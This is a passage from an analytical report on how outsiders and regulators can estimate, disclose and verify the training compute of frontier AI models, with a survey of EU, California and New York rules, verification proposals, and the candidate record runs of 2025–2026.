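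MiniMax's entire R&D spending on compute in the year to September 2025 was $141 million, so it can't have paid for such a run from that budget. Z.ai's $216 million would have been just enough, but only if the company had run no experiments and trained no other model. Z.ai could also have used its own machines, which the figure leaves out. For practical purposes, the budgets rule out a record run by either company in those periods, even if we know nothing about their data centres.

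The bound is much less useful for low thresholds. On the same favourable terms, 1e25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, would cost only about $4 million, or $16 million at $2 an hour and 35% utilisation. Most well-known developers can afford that, so a budget will rarely show that a model is below the threshold.

For the largest developers, the bound is too high to rule out anything of interest. At $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation, OpenAI's planned $50 billion for 2026 would buy about 60 runs the size of Grok 4's. OpenAI rents nearly all its chips, so its budget and fleet measure much the same thing. If it spent the $50 billion evenly over the year, 100 days of spending would buy 8.5e27 FLOP, compared with the ceiling of about 1.2e28 FLOP calculated earlier from its estimated July fleet. The agreement supports the fleet estimate but does not add a new limit on the size of a run.

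A budget can also be misleadingly low if a developer has prepaid for capacity or gets free computing time from an investor, and a lab like Google DeepMind may have no cloud bill at all. A budget therefore gives a reliable upper bound only if it covers all the computing power the developer used and outsiders know roughly what a chip-hour cost.

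## What developers report and what outsiders could verify

A developer knows quite precisely how much compute each of its training runs used. Its software counts the tokens, and its engineers can measure utilisation instead of assuming it. Outsiders have to estimate only because developers keep these figures to themselves. That could change if developers published the figures, by choice or because a law required it, or if someone independent checked the records.

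### From full papers to system cards

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave 175 billion parameters, 300 billion training tokens and a total of 3.14e23 FLOP. Any reader could check the total by assuming six operations per parameter per token, which gives 3.15e23. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, data, hardware and compute, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

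Leading developers now release each new model with a system card, a document about its abilities, risks and safeguards. The system cards of 2026 don't give the number of parameters, tokens or chip-hours. Meta described Llama 3's training in detail but published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Google published one for Gemini 2.5, but so late that British lawmakers complained.

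The best measure of this trend is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information about their flagship models as of May 2025. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Many of the questions had changed, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable, but the nine questions on compute were largely the same. Companies answered an average of 26% of those nine questions.

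| Compute questions answered, out of 9 | Companies |
|---|---|
| 9 | IBM, Writer |
| 4 | DeepSeek |
| 2 | AI21 Labs, Meta |
| 1 | Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI |
| 0 | Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI |

Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, disclosed the compute of their final training run. DeepSeek gave the duration and the type of chip. Nine companies said who had provided the computing power, which was the most common answer but is little help in estimating the size of a run. AI21 Labs had disclosed 6.0e23 FLOP for its 2024 flagship but gave no figure for its successor.

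In the search for the record run, which companies withhold information matters more than how much companies disclose on average. Wan and colleagues point out that the developers of the models with the highest estimated compute disclose the least. Developers that publish their models' weights disclose more. Anyone can count the parameters of such a model, so outsiders need only the number of training tokens to estimate its compute, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta had disclosed that number for theirs. In 2026, Reflection and Arcee published nearly everything needed to calculate the compute of Beam and Trinity Large. But Grok 4's estimated compute is about 140 times Beam's, so the best-documented runs of the year are far too small to hold the record.

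Disclosure also depends on whether anyone asks. In 2024, Wan and colleagues' project invited companies to submit reports, and several revealed their FLOP and hardware for the first time. Fourteen companies took part that year, and seven did in 2025. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined. One company said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for a business that serves other businesses.

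### The reasons for silence

The main commercial reason for secrecy is that companies now compete in large part on compute. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies spending heavily on infrastructure may see it as an advantage worth hiding. Copyright lawsuits give companies a separate reason to say little about their training data, including how much they used.

This argument is stronger for separate parameter and token counts than for a single FLOP total. From the separate counts, a competitor can learn how the developer balanced the size of its model against the amount of text. A competitor can learn much less about the method from a FLOP total, but can still see how much the developer was willing to spend. IBM even published a cost breakdown for its small Granite model, in which the final pre-training run accounted for $2 million of the $10 million total. However, IBM isn't racing to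 build the most capable model, so its openness doesn't show that OpenAI or Google could disclose as much without hurting their competitive position.

The security argument, that details of training could help others build dangerous models, probably applies more to training methods than to compute totals. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic and Google cite security for some of their silence but still describe how they protect their models from theft. They conclude that a company can give at least that level of detail with little or no loss of security. No one has shown the same for compute, but it is hard to see how knowing only that a run used 5e26 operations would help anyone train a model.

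### The European Union's duty to notify

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP in total. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets this duty. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

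Developers allocate chips before a large pre-training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate its total compute before they start. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week notification period begins then. If it is below, the developer must track its compute and notify later if the total passes the threshold. A notification must give the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3e25 FLOP, and explain how the developer estimated it.

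The figure in a notification may therefore be a forecast, so even an official who could see every notification would need later information to know which runs developers finished.

The guidelines are broad about what counts. As a general rule, developers should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

| Counts towards the total | Doesn't have to be counted |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Tests and safety evaluations |
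| Private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training of other models whose weights go into this one | Training of a larger model that this one learns from |
| | Training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |
| | Experiments that only teach the researchers something |
| | Calculations repeated to save memory |

The hypothetical developer from the first section used 5.0e26 FLOP for pre-training and reinforcement learning, 0.6e26 for synthetic practice material and 2e26 for an abandoned run. If the practice material is private, the total under the EU's rules is 5.6e26 FLOP. The abandoned run doesn't count, because it contributed at most some knowledge to the researchers. Epoch AI leaves out synthetic data, so it would count 5.0e26. The difference would be larger for a model trained on a great deal of private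 synthetic data, so a figure reported to the Commission can't be added to a ranking based on Epoch AI's estimates without adjustment.

Developers may use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If a developer reports 2.3e25 FLOP, the true value could therefore be anywhere from 1.6e25 to 3.0e25. That is still far more precise than an outside estimate, since even the estimates Epoch AI is most confident in could be off by a factor of three in either direction.

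The guidelines describe both the hardware method and the parameter method, and one of the Commission's examples shows that they can give different results. A model with about 1 billion parameters took 370,000 H100-hours to train, and the Commission calculates 6.5e23 FLOP by assuming 50% utilisation. A model of that size would have to process about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, while the largest token count among the Commission's other examples is 36 trillion. Utilisation was probably much lower than 50%, or some of the chip-hours went to something else.

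A company that modifies someone else's model can also acquire duties. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the usual test is whether the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, and that model already counts as posing systemic risk, the threshold becomes a third of 1e25 FLOP.

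The Commission learns the compute figure, but the public doesn't. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets, but the list doesn't give FLOP figures. The duty to notify depends on a developer's plans for the European market. When the rules took effect in August 2025, the Commission expected notifications for models that developers had trained, were training or were planning to train with a view to selling them in the EU. A company that trained a model only for its own use outside Europe would probably not have to notify anyone. The Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, so developers had little to fear from it when they trained the record models of 2025.

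### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and applies to models trained with more than 1e26 operations. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Synthetic data isn't on that list, so the hypothetical developer's total would be 5.0e26 FLOP under California's rules and 5.6e26 under the EU's.

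The law covers companies that "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, so it can apply to a company before training is finished. Most duties apply only to companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). These companies must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each new model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* adds that a state office must set up channels for reporting serious incidents and risk assessments. None of these documents has to state how much compute was used to train a model.

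An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to meet objections, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). An auditor with access to training records might have been the first outsider legally required to examine them.

New York's law will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that bring it closer to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same threshold of 1e26 operations as California's law and the same rule for later training. It applies to developers that have used that much compute or intend to.

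A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model above the threshold. The report must contain the release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also summarize their risk assessments. The report doesn't have to include the amount of compute, the number of parameters or tokens, or the training dates.

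Reporting requirements partly cover models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, a large developer has to send a state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. Officials might learn from a summary that an unreleased model exists, but the developer doesn't have to tell them how large the training run was.

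New York will also publish a list of the large developers that have registered. Registration requires names, addresses, owners and contacts, and failing to file costs $1,000 a day. A company that registers is in effect formally stating that it has trained a model above 1e26 FLOP or started to. The list will be useful because it will come from the companies instead of outside estimates, but it won't show which model passed the threshold, by how much, or whether the company finished training it.

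The list will also leave out any developer with revenue of $500 million or less. At $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilisation, 1e26 FLOP costs about $160 million, so a well-funded start-up could carry out such a run without appearing on the list. Small models trained to imitate larger ones are no longer covered either, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but this hardly matters for identifying the largest run, since most of the compute goes into training the larger model.

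New York's office may add reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency, so it could ask for compute figures without a new law.

### The federal duty that ended in 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 came closer to providing a way to tell whether the largest possible training run had been carried out. For the 15 months it was in force, companies had to tell the federal government about ongoing or planned training of models above 1e26 operations, whether or not they meant to release the models. The threshold was lower for models trained mainly on biological data.

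The order also required companies to report any computing cluster at one site that could in theory perform more than 1e20 operations per second, along with its location and total computing power. That threshold equals the combined 16-bit speed of about 101,000 H100s. Officials would therefore have had information about both the capacity of the largest clusters and the largest runs that companies had started or planned.

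The Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 to turn these duties into quarterly reports, but hadn't finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. xAI released Grok 4 almost six months later. The reports would not have been public, so the revocation reduced what officials knew much more than what outside researchers knew.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What the authorities learn | What the public learns | Unreleased models |
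|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 1e25 | The developer's estimate to two figures | The names of listed models | Covered if meant for the EU market |
| SB 53 (California) | 1e26 | Incidents and risk summaries, no compute figure | Reports on released models, no compute figure | Risk summaries only |
| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | 1e26 | As in California, plus company registrations | As in California, plus a list of large developers | Risk summaries only |
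| Executive Order 14110, until January 2025 | 1e26 | Ongoing and planned training, capacity of large clusters | Nothing | Covered |

### A threshold gives only a minimum

If a company appears on New York's list in 2027, outsiders won't be able to tell from the list whether its largest total so far is barely above 1e26 FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's estimated compute, or close to what its whole fleet could do in 100 days. For OpenAI, the fleet figure was about 1.2e28 FLOP by November 2026, more than a hundred times the lower total.

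Even the minimum applies to the model's total training compute, not to any single stage of training. A developer that pre-trained a model with 0.7e26 FLOP and later used 0.4e26 FLOP for reinforcement learning would pass the 1e26 threshold without having carried out a single computation of that size.

A transparency report isn't clear evidence that a model passed the threshold either. Developers may meet the requirement with an ordinary system card, and many also publish system cards for smaller models, so a reader can't tell from the card alone whether the law required it.

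Fixed thresholds also become less informative as models grow. In 2023, a model trained with more than 1e26 FLOP would have been the largest in the world. By mid-2025, Grok 4 had probably used five times that much. If legislators want such a list to show how large the largest training run is, they will have to raise the threshold regularly or ask developers how much compute they used.

### How to read a missing report

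No developer has announced a completed run of, say, 1e27 FLOP. How much this silence tells us depends on how likely a developer would be to announce one. Let *p* be the probability, before considering the silence, that a particular company has finished such a run, and *r* the probability that it would have reported the run if it had. Assume that companies never report runs that didn't happen. Bayes' rule then gives

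$$P(\text{run} \mid \text{no report}) = \frac{p\,(1-r)}{p\,(1-r) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose *p* is 30%, a number chosen only for illustration. If disclosure is voluntary and a company would publish the figure one time in ten, the probability after silence is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7} \approx 28\%$$

The silence has lowered the probability by only two percentage points. If the law required a public report and companies complied 95% of the time, the same silence would lower the probability to 2%.

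Any company could have carried out the largest run, so the last column of the table gives the probability that at least one of five such companies has finished a run of this size, assuming each company's outcome is independent of the others'.

| Rule on disclosure | Chance that a run is reported | One company, after silence | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before considering the silence | – | 30% | 83% |
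| Voluntary | 10% | 28% | 80% |
| Compulsory for released models, half of such models never released | 47.5% | 18% | 64% |
| Compulsory for all models | 95% | 2% | 10% |

In the third row, even with nearly perfect compliance, a rule that covers only released models would leave the chance of an unreported run at almost two in three, because it would miss internal models. The figures in the last column are probably all too high, because the companies aren't independent. They buy similar chips and respond to the same research, so if one has a reason to avoid very large runs, the others often have it too.

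The current situation is closest to the voluntary row. Two of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed the compute of their final run, and neither was a leading developer. For Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, even a 10% chance of a published FLOP figure may be too high. They are more likely to make a vaguer claim, as OpenAI did for Astra. If they make no claim at all, that is slightly stronger evidence that the run has not happened than if they only withhold a figure, but it is still weak. So a forecasting question decided by public estimates can resolve "no" even if the run took place.

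A developer may also not mention a completed run until it releases the model several months later. Silence is therefore weaker evidence against a run that would have finished last week than against one that would have finished a year ago.

If developers must report runs confidentially, an official who has received no notification can lower the probability that a run has happened to 2%, while the public's estimate stays at 30%. The EU's rules put the Commission in roughly this position for models intended for the European market. A newspaper report that the Commission had received no notification of a run above 1e27 FLOP would be much better evidence against such a run than the absence of an announcement.

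### What an inspector could establish from ordinary records

An inspector could check a developer's figure much as outsiders check published ones, but with better inputs. The inspector could get the number of chips and the start and end dates from the job logs, use measured speeds instead of an assumed utilisation, and take the active parameters and tokens from the training configuration. If the hardware and parameter methods then agreed as closely as they do for Beam, the inspector could distinguish almost any new record from Grok 4's.

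This requires access and some trust that the records are genuine, but no new technology. Financial auditors work under similar conditions. Most research on verification deals with a harder case, in which inspectors can't take a developer's word and the developer doesn't want to reveal its model.

### Shavit's proposal

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes the best-known design for that case. It aims to give governments high confidence that nobody is using large numbers of AI chips for a training run that breaks agreed rules. It would leave consumer devices alone and keep models, data and training settings confidential. The design has three parts.

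First, software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, in a form that an inspector could retrieve later. Second, the developer would keep enough information about each run to prove how it had produced those weights. Third, authorities would monitor the supply of chips, so that no one could build up a large stock without their knowledge.

Each part would provide information that outsiders now have to estimate. Monitoring the chip supply would show how many chips there are. The snapshots would show that a chip held a particular model at a particular time, and the training records would show how many operations it took to train that model.

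Large runs suit this kind of checking because they use so many chips. If inspectors examined one chip in every 10,000 at random, their sample would include about ten chips from a 100,000-chip run, and the chance of missing the run entirely would be about 1 in 22,000. The inspectors could then ask the developer which run each snapshot came from.

To prove that a training record is genuine, Shavit relies on a new variant of proof-of-learning, a method Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the training data used between them. The inspector picks some of these intervals, repeats the training from the copy at the start of each, and checks that the result is close to the copy at the end. The inspector can't require an exact match, because chips may add numbers in a slightly different order each time. A developer could remove these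 differences, but only by training much more slowly, as in the OPEN-1B run.

Repeating even a small part of a record run takes a lot of compute. One per cent of a run the size of Grok 4's is 5e24 FLOP, nearly four times the compute used for all of Trinity Large's training. A thousand H100s at 35% utilisation would take about five and a half months to do it. Inspectors would probably have to repeat much less than 1%, or use the developer's own chips under supervision.

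Researchers have tested parts of this approach on a small scale. Jia and colleagues tried proof-of-learning on image classifiers, and Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested a related method on small language models in 2023. The complete system, which would take snapshots from the chips and monitor the chip supply, is still a proposal. It would need chip makers and several governments to cooperate.

### Telling training from serving

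Other proposals would use signals from outside the model, such as a data centre's power draw or the traffic between its chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) considers how cloud companies could help governments identify large training runs by their customers. A cloud company already knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and it can observe some of the customer's activity without seeing the customer's data.

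The signals exist because the chips in a pre-training run work in step. Meta reported in its Llama 3 paper that when its chips started or stopped together, the data centre's power draw could change instantly by tens of megawatts. By contrast, in a data centre that serves users, small groups of chips answer separate requests, so total power draw rises and falls with demand over the day.

Pre-training also requires chips to exchange data across the whole cluster, while most traffic during serving stays within the group of chips that holds one copy of the model.

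Such signals would be most useful for finding out how long a run lasted, since they could distinguish pre-training from the other work a cluster does before a release. They would not directly give the number of FLOP, because chips can draw nearly full power at very different utilisations.

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from serving, because chips do the same kind of calculation when a model generates attempts at tasks as when it answers users. In a run like Beam's, where most chips generate attempts, anyone relying on power or traffic alone would mistake much of this stage for serving.

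Meta's power swings show that a very large run leaves a visible trace, but they don't show that the method works. To test it, researchers would have to classify the activity at many large sites and compare the results with what the owners know they were running. Few outsiders could do that without the owners' help.

### Outside evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company would let independent evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. These evaluators are meant to improve safety, not count FLOP, but they could tell whether a very large run is under way far more easily than someone counting fans in satellite images.

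The terms of their access would determine how much they could establish about a run's size. They would need the job logs and the training configuration, including those of models that the company doesn't intend to release. Whether the public learned anything would depend on what they were free to publish. A statement such as "no completed run above 1e27 FLOP" would reveal little about a company's methods and would settle the question for that company better than any outside estimate could. However, the two promises cover only Anthropic and OpenAI, and another developer carried out the largest known run.

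## The largest known runs and the unconfirmed ones of 2026

Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and Grok 3's in February 2025, the largest known training run grew 22-fold, or almost exactly fivefold a year. Over the next 21 months, it grew by about 9%. Either developers stopped carrying out larger runs or they stopped disclosing enough for outsiders to recognise one.

### The record since GPT-4

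Only four models have held the record since March 2023, going by Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Released | FLOP | Multiple of previous record | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | – | Reported chips and duration (low precision) |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0e25 | 2.4 | Test scores and some hardware details (low precision) |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6e26 | 9.2 | Training time, available chips and company statements (high precision) |
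| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5e26 | 1.1 | Scaled up from Grok 3 on assumptions |

All four figures are outside estimates, and the order at the top is uncertain. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 shortly after Grok 3. Epoch AI estimates from test scores that GPT-4.5 used 6.4e25 FLOP, which would put it far behind. But the evidence about its cluster, described earlier, is consistent with as much as 5.6e26, slightly more than Grok 4. Claude Opus 4 is the only other model on the same list above 1e26, at 1.5e26, and Epoch AI calls that estimate speculative.

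Grok 4 ranks first according to a summary file that may be out of date. Epoch AI aims to add major models to its database within two weeks of their release, but it can add a model without a compute figure. Epoch AI did not announce a new record in any of the titles it published between 4 November and 3 December 2026.

### Reconstructing the Grok 4 figure

xAI disclosed ratios instead of amounts. It presented Grok 4's pre-training as equal in scale to Grok 3's. It also said that it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning as for Grok 3, as Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. And according to TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025), it spent equal amounts on the two stages. The three claims are consistent if Grok 3's reinforcement learning took a tenth as much compute as its pre-training.

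To convert these ratios into FLOP, an outsider needs to know Grok 3's pre-training compute. One starting point is Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6e26 FLOP for Grok 3. Another is about 3e26 FLOP, because xAI claimed that Grok 3 took about ten times as much compute as Grok 2, which Epoch AI puts at 3.0e25 FLOP.

The outsider also has to decide whether xAI used "equal compute" to mean equal numbers of operations or equal chip time. During reinforcement learning, chips perform far fewer useful operations per second while they generate attempts at tasks, so if xAI meant equal chip time, reinforcement learning might account for only a quarter as many operations as pre-training.

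| Grok 3's pre-training | Total for Grok 4 if the stages had equal operations | Total if they had equal chip time |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0e26 | 6.0e26 | 3.8e26 |
| 4.6e26 | 9.2e26 | 5.8e26 |

Epoch AI's figure of 5e26 is within this range but only 0.4e26 above its figure for Grok 3. Either Epoch AI counted the additional reinforcement learning as a small fraction of the total, or it had lowered its estimate for Grok 3 by then.

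Epoch AI's other figure for Grok 4, 246 million H100-hours, gives a separate way to estimate its training compute. Suppose pre-training and reinforcement learning each took half of that time. With 8-bit arithmetic and utilisation of 40% in pre-training and 20% in reinforcement learning, the total is 5.3e26 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's compute figure. With 16-bit arithmetic and utilisation of 40% and 10%, the total is 2.2e26 FLOP.

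Together, these calculations give a range of 2.2e26 to 9.2e26 FLOP, so 5e26 could be wrong by about a factor of two in either direction. In 2025, Transformer reported a rumour that xAI had already completed a run of 1e27 FLOP, which the top of this range may explain. Transformer called the claim dubious and noted that other estimates were closer to 1e26.

Epoch AI also estimates that the training used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. It calculated this figure and the cost from the same chip-hours, so neither independently supports the compute estimate.

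Outsiders also don't know whether xAI pre-trained a new base model for Grok 4 or continued training Grok 3's. xAI charged the same price for using either model, which is weak evidence that they share a base. If they do, Grok 4's total training compute still includes the compute used to train the base, but the largest single stretch of computation was Grok 3's pre-training in late 2024 and early 2025.

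### How far the record is behind the trend

Epoch AI gives a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold for the yearly growth in training compute. Growth at those rates from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP in July 2025 would have brought the record to between 3.5e27 and 6.3e27 FLOP by early December 2026. The central rate of fivefold gives 4.8e27 FLOP, nearly ten times the known record.

This comparison probably overstates the shortfall. Epoch AI's trend follows the five largest models at any given time, and Grok 3 was far larger than the others when it came out, so the rest of the field could grow fivefold a year for some time without setting a new record.

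Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, is a better starting point for projecting the rest of the field. A developer that started from its 1.5e26 FLOP and increased training compute fivefold a year would have passed Grok 4 in about February 2026 and reached 1.8e27 FLOP by December. This more cautious calculation still gives a new record in 2026, but not a run of 5e27 FLOP.

### The candidates of 2026

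At least two models released in 2026 may have broken the record, and SpaceXAI was training others that could.

| Candidate | Public claims about its scale | Did the run finish? | Rough estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | Anthropic's largest model when announced; rumoured to have 10 trillion parameters | Yes | 6e26 to 1.3e27 |
| GPT-5.5 | None from OpenAI | Yes | No more than Astra |
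| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's largest run, on more than 100,000 chips | Yes | 1.7e26 to 1.6e27 |
| Grok V9-Medium | 1.5 trillion parameters | Pre-training, at least | Probably below 1e26 for pre-training |
| Grok 4.8 | None | Pre-training only, by 10 November | Unknown |
| Two larger Grok models | 6 and 10 trillion parameters | No public sign of it | Unknown |

The estimates in the last column come from the calculations below. None of them is precise enough to settle whether a model broke the record.

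### Claude Mythos and Fable

Anthropic has certainly finished training Mythos, since it has released several versions. The latest, Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November with its more widely available counterpart, Fable 5.2, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*. A new version number doesn't show that Anthropic pre-trained a new base model, because a developer can also improve an existing one with more reinforcement learning.

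The published compute figures for Mythos are speculation. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model's abilities, quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who guessed around 1e27 FLOP based on Anthropic's overall chip supply. The analysis describes this figure as roughly in line with the long-term trend.

Other independent commentators have put a model of this class at 1.3e27 FLOP. They assume that a leading developer had 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing power in late 2025 and used 300 megawatts of it for pre-training. That would power about 200,000 H100s, or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips with about the same combined speed. They further assume 8-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation and a run of three months:

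$$200{,}000 \times 2\times10^{15} \times 0.40 \times 7.9\times10^{6} \approx 1.3\times10^{27}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Of these assumptions, the total power is the best supported, since it fits the 1.4 gigawatts reported for Anthropic. The 300 megawatts for pre-training is a guess. A utilisation of 40% at 8 bits is optimistic, since it would make each chip twice as fast as Meta measured for Llama 3. If Anthropic's chips ran only as fast as Meta's, the total compute would be about 6.3e26 FLOP. Greenblatt's guess isn't independent evidence for the higher figure, because he also started from Anthropic's supply of chips.

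A different estimate, based on Anthropic's spending, puts its largest run of 2025 at about 5.6e26 FLOP. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023, and the company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 16 times as much. The estimate starts from Claude 3 Opus, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.6e25 FLOP, and scales it up by the growth in spending and by an assumed 49% yearly gain in computing speed per dollar, the rate Epoch AI finds for AI chips in general. It also assumes that Anthropic kept devoting the same share of its spending to its largest run, and the figure for Claude 3 Opus is itself inferred from test scores.

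A comparison with Claude Opus 4 gives a similar result. The commentators behind the 1.3e27 figure doubt that Mythos took more than four times as much pre-training compute as recent Opus models. Four times Epoch AI's speculative figure for Opus 4 is 6e26.

All these estimates are above Grok 4's 5e26, though some only barely. The highest is only 2.6 times Grok 4's figure, and even two of Epoch AI's most confident estimates would have to differ by a factor of 4.7 for us to be 95% confident which run was larger. Mythos therefore more likely than not used more training compute than Grok 4, but the evidence is weak.

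### What a parameter count says about compute

The rumour about Mythos's size adds little evidence. According to vc.ru's *Илон Маск заявил, что xAI обучает модель на 10 трлн параметров*, it came from developers who had read leaked drafts from Anthropic's website. Anthropic confirmed that it was developing its largest model but gave no exact figures.

Ten trillion is a total parameter count, but training compute depends on the number of active parameters and the amount of training text. About an eighth of the parameters may be active in older sparse models, compared with about one in 33 in DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, while the commentators who estimated 1.3e27 FLOP assume about 120 tokens per active parameter. The table applies these values to three model sizes.

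| Total parameters | 1 in 33 active, 36 trillion tokens | 1 in 8 active, 36 trillion tokens | 1 in 8 active, 120 tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 trillion | 9.8e24 | 4.1e25 | 2.5e25 |
| 6 trillion | 3.9e25 | 1.6e26 | 4.1e26 |
| 10 trillion | 6.5e25 | 2.7e26 | 1.1e27 |

Not counting any reinforcement learning, training a model with 10 trillion parameters could have taken between an eighth of Grok 4's compute and more than twice as much. The figure at the bottom right nearly matches the 1.3e27 FLOP estimated from chips, but the agreement isn't strong evidence, because the commentators chose the number of active parameters to make good use of that much compute. Once they assumed that one parameter in eight was active, the two figures were bound to be close.

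### GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's statement that Astra was its largest training run and used more than 100,000 chips is the most direct evidence for any candidate. As calculated earlier, 100,000 of these chips equal about 253,000 H100s. At 35% utilisation with 16-bit arithmetic, they would perform 7.6e26 FLOP in 100 days, about one and a half times Grok 4's total. They would perform 1.7e26 FLOP in 60 days at the 13% overall rate of Reflection's Beam, or 1.6e27 in 150 days at 50%. With 8-bit arithmetic, these totals could be up to twice as high.

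OpenAI's comparison with its own earlier runs implies that Astra used more compute than GPT-4.5, provided OpenAI was comparing total compute and not, for example, the number of chips. Estimates based on GPT-4.5's cluster put its training compute between 1.2e26 and 5.6e26 FLOP. If the top figure is right, Astra also exceeded Grok 4's estimated total, but the bottom figure would only place Astra above 1.2e26 FLOP.

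The same statement also limits how much training compute GPT-5.5 could have used, since OpenAI released it before Astra. Some commentators think GPT-5.5, or its base model after further training, might have reached 1.3e27 FLOP. If so, Astra must have used at least as much. On 100,000 chips at 35% utilisation, that would have taken 172 days with 16-bit arithmetic or 86 days with 8-bit. Both are possible, so the statement doesn't rule out 1.3e27 FLOP for GPT-5.5.

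*Data Insights* gives Astra a score of 166 on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, two points above Fable 5.1. This small lead doesn't show which model took more compute to train, because both developers use reinforcement learning heavily and may differ in how efficiently they use it. By 17 November, Epoch AI had also tested a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra. As with Anthropic's updates, the new version number doesn't show whether OpenAI did another large pre-training run.

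### The large Grok models

In April 2026, Musk wrote on X that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once: an image and video generator, two models with 1 trillion parameters, two with 1.5 trillion, and two larger ones. The vc.ru article gives 4.6 and 10 trillion for the larger pair. Other accounts of the post give 6 and 10 trillion, and Musk had announced 6 trillion for Grok 5 in November 2025. The 4.6 trillion figure is probably an error, since the article also gets the area of Colossus 2 wrong, giving it as 92,000 square kilometres, about the size of Portugal.

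If Musk's post is right, SpaceXAI had begun training these models, but the post doesn't show how many chips each one had. Epoch AI estimated in April that the whole site had the equivalent of 556,000 H100s. Divided equally, that would have been about 79,000 per model, fewer than the roughly 100,000 H100s that xAI is thought to have used for Grok 3.

At least one of the models got further. In June, xAI said that Grok V9-Medium, with 1.5 trillion parameters, had finished training, according to Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026). The run is unlikely to have set a record for training compute. If one in eight parameters was active, pre-training would have needed 444 trillion tokens to reach 5e26 FLOP, 12 times as many as Qwen3 used. The model could have reached that total with less text only if a much larger share of its parameters was active or it underwent an enormous amount of reinforcement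 learning.

"Finished training" may also refer only to pre-training. In a November update on Grok 4.8, Musk wrote "Training (aka pre-training) is done", according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*. Reinforcement learning was still under way, and he planned a limited release later that week. In Musk's usage, then, training can be done weeks or months before the model's parameters are final.

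Grok 4.8's size isn't public, and you can't tell from a version number which of the seven models a release came from. That includes Grok 4.6, which SpaceXAI released on 12 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

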